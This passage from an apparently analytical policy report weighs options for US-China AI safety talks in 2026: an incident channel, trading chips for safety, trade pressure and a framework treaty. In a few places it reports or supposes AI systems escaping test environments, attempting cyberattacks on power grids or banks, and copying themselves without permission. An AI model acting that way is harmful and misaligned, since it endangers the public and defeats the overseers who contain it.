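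A narrow understanding on AI, at least as Bessent described it, can evidently survive a dispute over chips. The US chip rule imposed a real loss on Chinese AI companies, but China neither cancelled the summit nor publicly withdrew from the AI talks. Xi even greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

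It was a fairly gentle test, however. China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies that week, and a quarrel with its most important guest would have been embarrassing. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January, and both leaders wanted to keep it. Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips, according to Bessent, so the Chinese government may have cared less about access to American hardware than it once did. The rule on rented computing power was too new for anyone to know how much it would hurt.

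The wider relationship may also have linked the issues, although no text recorded it. The governments resumed talking about AI while they were easing their trade war, and the same two officials handled both subjects. Each side could retaliate if the other went too far, China by restricting rare earths and the United States by raising tariffs, so both had reason to contain any single dispute. If that is why the AI talks survived, they depended on the trade truce and could fail with it, even though neither side had tied them to it. All six meetings took place while the two governments were trying to steady their relations, so the effects of a narrow agenda cannot be separated from those of a good atmosphere.

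The agreements also required little of either country. Lonergan argues that the September measures are not arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. An incident channel resembles the nuclear-command pledge in the earlier example, which was worth +1 to each country, so neither needed a concession to accept it. Such agreements cannot show that governments would accept a measure they see as a loss, such as testing disclosure, which China valued at −2 in that example, without getting something in return.

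The military understanding sounds like a bigger concession, since it would rule out some uses of a technology that both armed forces are developing. But "major" has no agreed meaning, and an outsider could hardly check whether a human had made a decision or merely approved it. That same month, the United States also joined Russia in blocking negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. If the United States had expected the understanding to constrain its forces, it would probably have been as cautious in Shenzhen as it was in Geneva.

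The next item on Bessent's list would provide better evidence. If China agreed to let Americans see the results of tests on unreleased models while chip controls stayed in place, that would suggest that a demanding commitment can be negotiated separately. If China asked for chips first, the case for trading chips for such commitments would be stronger.

### Whether the channel would work in a crisis

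The channel is the most concrete product of these talks, but there are good reasons to doubt it would help when most needed. The governments have not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. A duty officer who receives a warning has to know which laboratory to call and who has the authority to order a system shut down.

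The two sides may also disagree about what deserves a warning. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might regard a foreign model that spreads political material as an incident, while the Americans would call it free speech. Each side might start to ignore alerts if it received them for things it did not consider dangerous.

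When a government says that an AI attack was an accident, the message may not reassure the other side and can make it more suspicious. Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory attacks China's power grid, and the Chinese government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the attack is deliberate. The United States then says it was an accident, as a deliberate attacker always would. If the United States would admit a real accident only half the time, because companies hide accidents or lawyers delay the message, China's estimate should rise to one in three once the message arrives. If the United States always admitted accidents, the estimate would stay at 20 per cent, and China would have learned nothing about American intentions.

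A message becomes persuasive when it contains something an attacker would not want to send, such as working instructions for stopping the agent. If an attacker would send these only one time in ten, and the United States would send them after half of real accidents, receiving them lowers the chance of a deliberate attack to about 5 per cent. But the instructions could reveal how the model works and where its security failed, so a government would have to decide quickly whether to share these secrets with a rival.

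China has also cut off contact when relations were bad. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, it cancelled several military talks and suspended talks on climate change. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The climate suspension is especially worrying for the AI talks because Geopolitechs compares China's approach to the two. A government that treats a dialogue as a sign of good relations can suspend it to show displeasure, even over an unrelated dispute.

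Chinese officials also doubt that the United States is reliable. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese observers think that Congress or a later president could undermine any agreement, and some fear that an American government would one day use China's concessions as evidence that China had failed to comply. If China reported an incident honestly, the report could be used in the same way.

Supporters of the channel mostly accept that the countries will remain rivals. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wants practical cooperation alongside competition and finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without official AI talks. CNAS (2026) expects no joint solutions, but argues that talks could keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders contain one. It considers military AI the most tractable subject because both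 countries want to avoid unintended escalation.

The best reply to the problem of belief is for the two governments to make a habit of using the channel before a crisis, as Kelly and colleagues propose. If officials had exchanged dozens of reports about minor incidents, they would have a common vocabulary and some record of each other's honesty, and silence after a serious accident would be informative. The Cold War hotline and the annual naval meetings survived bad periods partly because both sides had already found them useful. The planned memorandum on military communications could also give the two countries a second channel if one side stopped answering the first.

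Many AI accidents would also happen when the United States and China were not already in a confrontation. If an agent escaped from a laboratory and began attacking banks in several countries, China would want to know how to stop it, and technical details from the United States would be useful even if China distrusted its motives. The channel is likely to work best in a case like that, and worst in a crisis over Taiwan, when each government would expect the other to lie.

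## The proposals: narrow talks, chips for safety, trade pressure and a framework treaty

Since the Beijing summit of May 2026, analysts have argued over what the United States and China should try to agree on next, and what each should offer or threaten to reach a deal. Most favour narrow talks on safety alone, an exchange of chips for safety, or pressure on China. Some legal scholars instead prefer a framework treaty open to every country.

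### Narrow talks

The case for keeping AI safety apart from chips and tariffs has three premises:

1. Both governments fear some of the same extreme risks, such as criminals using a model to attack banks.
2. Safety depends mostly on sustained work inside each country, which a reluctant government will do badly.
3. The two countries do not trust each other enough for binding agreements, and their other disputes would make agreement harder still.

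They should therefore talk about how to test for those risks and reduce them, whatever happens over trade.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, puts most weight on the shared fear. He notes that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that a co-founder of Anthropic found its results similar to his company's. Singer would have the two countries start by discussing methods, such as how to organise the "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it. Neither side would reveal specialist knowledge of biology or the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data. He rejects chips for safety, and considers a grand bargain to end the AI rivalry unrealistic and undesirable.

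*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks for its own security, regardless of what the other did, and they would exchange some information about threats and safeguards. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. He also thinks American officials could learn from China's system for registering and testing models. But if Chinese officials want only looser chip controls, he would walk away, because safety work done as a "half-hearted concession" will not succeed.

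Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wanted the September talks insulated from the rest of the economic contest. For her, success meant each side could see what the other feared and how it was responding. There is also a political reason to keep aims modest. An essay from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) warns that a deal that looks one-sided may provoke a backlash, and that big, flashy deals could leave relations weaker under the next American administration.

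However, shared interest may never produce a limit that requires sacrifice. A government that does only what suits it will refuse any measure it expects to lose from, as China refused testing disclosure in the earlier example. Officials could compare red-team methods for years without either country delaying a model. Sheehan accepts that his approach might be insufficient and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

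His best reply is that information can change what is in a government's interest. Suppose a government values three months of extra tests on a new model at 3. It loses 1 from the delay if its rival is testing just as carefully, and 5 if the rival is rushing ahead. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival is rushing, it expects to lose 3.8 and skips the tests. If talks lower that estimate to 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to 2.2 and it runs the tests, which makes the model safer without anyone making a concession.

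Talks could also raise the estimate. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. An American official who learned more about the other five might become more eager to rush. Information also cannot make a government accept a limit that it would dislike even if everyone else obeyed it.

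Sheehan's point about half-hearted concessions is persuasive for testing, because a tester who doesn't care will miss things and outsiders may not be able to tell. It is less persuasive for a cap on computing power, because inspectors could check compliance regardless of the government's motives. The Soviet Union stopped collecting its exit tax because it wanted trade, and emigrants still benefited. Sheehan's argument is a good reason to keep chips out of talks about testing, but not out of every agreement on AI.

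The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to cover the pace of frontier development without being taken over by chip controls. It suggests that the two governments first define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, and publish their latest research on controlling AI models. Publishing would be worthwhile even if only the United States did it, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their own open models safer.

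The Center suspects that the Chinese Communist Party sees an uncontrolled American model as a greater danger to its rule than any Chinese model. This would explain why China might want American companies to slow down, but it gives China much less reason to slow its own companies, which the Center believes the party thinks it has under control.

### Chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States should consider loosening its chip controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to a May 2026 survey of the debate by the news site Domino Theory. Put formally, the argument runs:

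1. China will not accept costly safety commitments unless it gets something in return.
2. It resents the chip controls, so it would value relief from them.
3. The controls have not stopped China from building powerful AI, so the United States would give up less than their supporters think.

An exchange could therefore leave both countries better off.

The last two premises come from Mallaby, who calls the controls "an act of aggression", and the other comes from bargaining theory. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and argues that the American approach is undoing progress towards any global framework for AI safety. Chinese officials criticised the controls in Geneva in 2024 but are not known to have proposed an exchange.

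Critics reply that China could break its promise at any time, but the United States could not take back the chips it had sold. American officials had this in mind in 2022, when, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), they wanted controls in place before Chinese companies could acquire Nvidia's H100 chips.

Delivering the chips in stages would reduce the risk. Suppose the United States released 100,000 chips in ten equal shipments, each after China had disclosed another round of test results. If China stopped after three rounds, it would have 30,000 chips and the United States would have three sets of results. The arrangement would be weakest after the last shipment, when China would have no further delivery to lose unless it expected to want newer chips later.

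Another answer is to rent out computing power instead of selling chips. American cloud companies could cut off a Chinese customer within hours, although they could not take back a model it had already trained. Technical locks on the chips look less promising. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes easier export terms for chips with built-in security features, but excludes China because it might get around those features.

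A more awkward objection is that China may not want the chips. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China's internet regulator has repeatedly told companies not to buy from Nvidia. When President Trump approved sales of more powerful chips in December 2025, the Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some of them and exclude them from subsidies, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers have a strong incentive to build a supply chain that needs no foreign help.

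Chinese companies still have a use for American hardware, despite the government's reluctance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected foreign chips to supply whatever Chinese manufacturers could not produce. Until the new chip rule of November 2026, Chinese developers were also renting American computing power abroad.

The value of access depends on how fast China's own chip industry grows. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares a policy of letting Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud providers with one of strict controls. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use.

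| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production struggles, rental would cut the American lead from 17 times to 5 times, a large concession for which China ought to offer a lot in return. If production goes well, rental would cut the lead only from 5 times to 3 times. Nobody knows which will happen, and each side has reason to be optimistic about its own prospects. A Chinese government that expects its factories to succeed will offer little, while an American government that expects them to fail will ask for a lot. These different forecasts would make a trade harder, although Sebenius pointed out that differences in forecasts can also make one easier.

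The United States has also been selling the concession to its own chipmakers instead of trading it with China. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*), and in December it asked for 25 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment saw no sign that Trump had received anything from China for the December decision. Offering China chips it can already buy gains the United States nothing, though the United States could still threaten to withdraw them.

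MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, suggests tying safety to access to hosting services. A neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model against them before release. The United States could require cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model had passed before hosting it. China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. MacCarthy would start with only an exchange of information, with no expectation of agreement.

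Both countries could lose something under this plan. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. The link is also easier to defend than a swap of chips for test results, because the test determines whether the product is safe to admit. The plan's weakness is that anyone who has already downloaded an open model can keep using it after a site removes it.

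### Trade pressure

In September 2026, after unreleased American models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, take up the question of how to bring China along:

1. A slowdown should apply to both countries.
2. China will not agree to one that leaves it permanently in second place.
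3. The United States can make the absence of a deal worse for China by threatening to throttle it.

The United States should therefore be ready to use that threat to obtain a mutual slowdown. The proposal does not call for an all-out race. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, Goldstein and Salib had argued that international collaboration was the rational American response.

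The threat of throttling will not persuade China to sign an agreement that it considers worse than being throttled. Suppose China would lose 4 units of value from a freeze at today's levels, because it expects to catch up, and 3 from throttling. It would refuse the freeze unless the pressure came with better terms. If the terms let Chinese developers close part of the gap before both countries stopped, China might lose only 2, and it would sign.

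A government could restrict trade in general, or only the chips and computing power that Chinese AI companies get from abroad. The narrower restriction resembles chips for safety, because threatening to tighten chip controls and promising to relax them might lead to the same arrangement.

China can retaliate, and has done so. It answered American controls on advanced computing with broad controls on critical minerals, according to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* describes how, in May 2025, the United States warned companies around the world that using Huawei's chips would violate its export controls, and China tightened its licences for rare earths. American farmers lost billions of dollars in soybean sales that autumn while trade talks stalled. McFaul (2026) estimates in *How To Manage Tech Competition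 with China* that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Temporary pressure would cost less than a lasting break, but the estimate gives China a reason to doubt that the United States would carry out a broad threat.

Supporters of pressure can reply that the 2025 escalation ended in negotiation, since both governments spent that summer backing down. But both also became more determined to depend less on each other, which would weaken later threats. That is a serious drawback if a slowdown has to last for years.

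Pressure would also strengthen a suspicion already widespread in China. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned before the September talks that AI safety could become another means of containment. In the state-run Global Times, Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who think American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to hold China back. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist describes mentioning Soviet-American nuclear coordination to a Chinese counterpart, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

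A slowdown that visibly restrained American companies too would be the most convincing answer to this suspicion. One condition Chinese state television set for the talks was that any rules should apply equally to American firms. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already partly met this condition. The government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, while it exempted Chinese open models from its voluntary testing framework. Chinese officials might still ask why the United States had to make threats abroad while restraining its own companies.

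### A framework treaty

A framework convention sets general duties and institutions first and leaves the specific duties to later agreements, called protocols. Writing in 2024, Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, compare it with the "piecemeal" alternative, a separate treaty for each problem with no arrangement for adding to it. They favour the framework for these reasons:

1. AI issues affect one another, so isolated treaties will leave gaps and may conflict.
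2. Governments can agree on broad aims before they can agree on details, and the details will change with the technology.
3. Without a common treaty, the United States and its allies may write one set of rules while China leads poorer countries in writing another.

A narrow treaty can cause problems outside its subject, as the Montreal Protocol did. It encouraged manufacturers to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to agree on a correction. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the case to illustrate a drawback of dividing governance among separate institutions. Similarly, a cap on computing power for training might lead AI developers to use more of it after training, where the cap would not apply.

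A framework convention ties issues together only loosely. A state usually has to join the convention before it can join a protocol, but it can join the convention and refuse the protocols. The framework would keep all the states in the same negotiations, but it would not by itself give them something in return for promises they would otherwise refuse to make.

The usual complaint is that such treaties are slow and empty. Villalobos and Maas are frank about this, and record how long several protocols took to enter into force after their parent conventions did:

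| Subject | Later agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biodiversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biodiversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

The slower of the UN panel's estimates is that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would double 17 times during a ten-year delay. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who sees the need for a framework as a sign of political stalemate and so thinks the protocols are likely to be hard to negotiate too.

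Adding countries makes talks slower still. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round needed 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues expect particular difficulty when a few states have much larger stakes in a technology than the rest, or when companies know far more about it than governments do, and both are true of AI.

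Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid in reply. The convention would include detailed, verifiable duties wherever governments already agree, and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach, setting precise rules on transport and adding a protocol on liability later. An AI convention could also list the protocols members must negotiate and set deadlines for them. Members would get access to markets and to some of the benefits of AI only if they met the convention's standards.

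Deadlines are the least convincing part of this plan. Governments met the deadline they set in 1995 for a nuclear test ban, but the ban is still not in force. Conditional access is more promising, since trade restrictions probably helped the Montreal Protocol gain members. But the United States and China control most of what a convention could offer, so without their consent it would have little to withhold.

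The hybrid also needs common ground on details, which has probably shrunk since 2024. Villalobos and Maas suggest prohibiting, among other systems, advanced ones capable of longer-range planning. Companies in both countries now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban worded that broadly would threaten existing businesses. A narrower ban might still be possible, for instance on systems that copy themselves without permission.

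Maas co-wrote both works, and the earlier one, with Cihon and colleagues, is more cautious. It considers whether a single institution, rather than a single treaty, should govern AI. They concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also doubted that a central body could combine wide membership with strict rules. Negotiators dropped legal obligations from the Paris Agreement largely so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. They discuss the option of moving parts of a subject into separate treaties, so that powerful states can ratify at least some of them. For military AI, these might cover testing standards, liability and limits on use.

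The two positions are compatible if the framework imposes few obligations. Governments could use it to identify conflicts between agreements and exchange scientific findings, while smaller groups negotiated the demanding rules. But such a framework would add little to the UN panel and Dialogue, where governments can already do both.

### What the authors disagree about

One of the factual disputes is whether China would overtake the United States during a slowdown. Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks people who fear this misjudge China's capabilities, much as Americans once wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles. Rhodium estimates that the American advantage in computing power will be at least sevenfold in 2027 under either policy, which gives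 Vagle some support. But a good model depends on more than computing power, and Chinese developers have done well with less of it.

If the United States has room to slow AI development first, it could reassure China by showing restraint and would have less need for threats. If it doesn't, Hal Brands is right to insist, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), that China show restraint in return.

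Another factual dispute is whether a large American lead makes safety easier. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under President Biden, wants tighter controls alongside narrow talks, so that the United States can choose its own rules and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that companies on both sides will cut corners if Chinese models catch up. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replies that a strategy of denial will make technical talks harder. All three could be partly right, since a wide gap may ease the pressure on the leader but give the follower more reason to skip tests and less reason to talk.

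The evidence on Chinese attitudes is mixed as well. Thorbecke notes that China's monthly output of papers on frontier safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, but that half the leading developers have a poor record of publishing test results. Chinese researchers may be taking the risks seriously sooner than Chinese companies.

Other disagreements come from wanting different things:

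| Author | Main aim | What the author would link to it |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Better tests for extreme risks | Nothing |
| Sheehan | Better safety work in each country | Nothing |
| Thorbecke | Mutual visibility | Nothing |
| Center for American Progress | Talks on slowing development | Nothing |
| Mallaby | A safety pact | Looser chip controls |
| MacCarthy | Common tests before release | Access to markets for AI models |
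| Goldstein and Salib | A mutual slowdown | The threat of throttling |
| Villalobos and Maas | General duties, then specific ones | Markets and the benefits of AI |

Those who mainly want information see no need to offer anything in return, while most of those who want commitments look for something to offer or withhold. Singer could be right that chips have no place in a discussion of red teams, and Goldstein and Salib could be right that China will not slow down without getting something in return. The exception is the Center for American Progress, which hopes that fear alone will bring China to discuss a burdensome limit. Its proposal is modest enough to try because it asks only for a conversation about slowing down.

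The United States would find it hard to threaten China while keeping AI talks separate from trade, because Bessent and He Lifeng handle both. If it threatened to throttle Chinese companies, He Lifeng would be unlikely to carry on discussing testing methods the next day.
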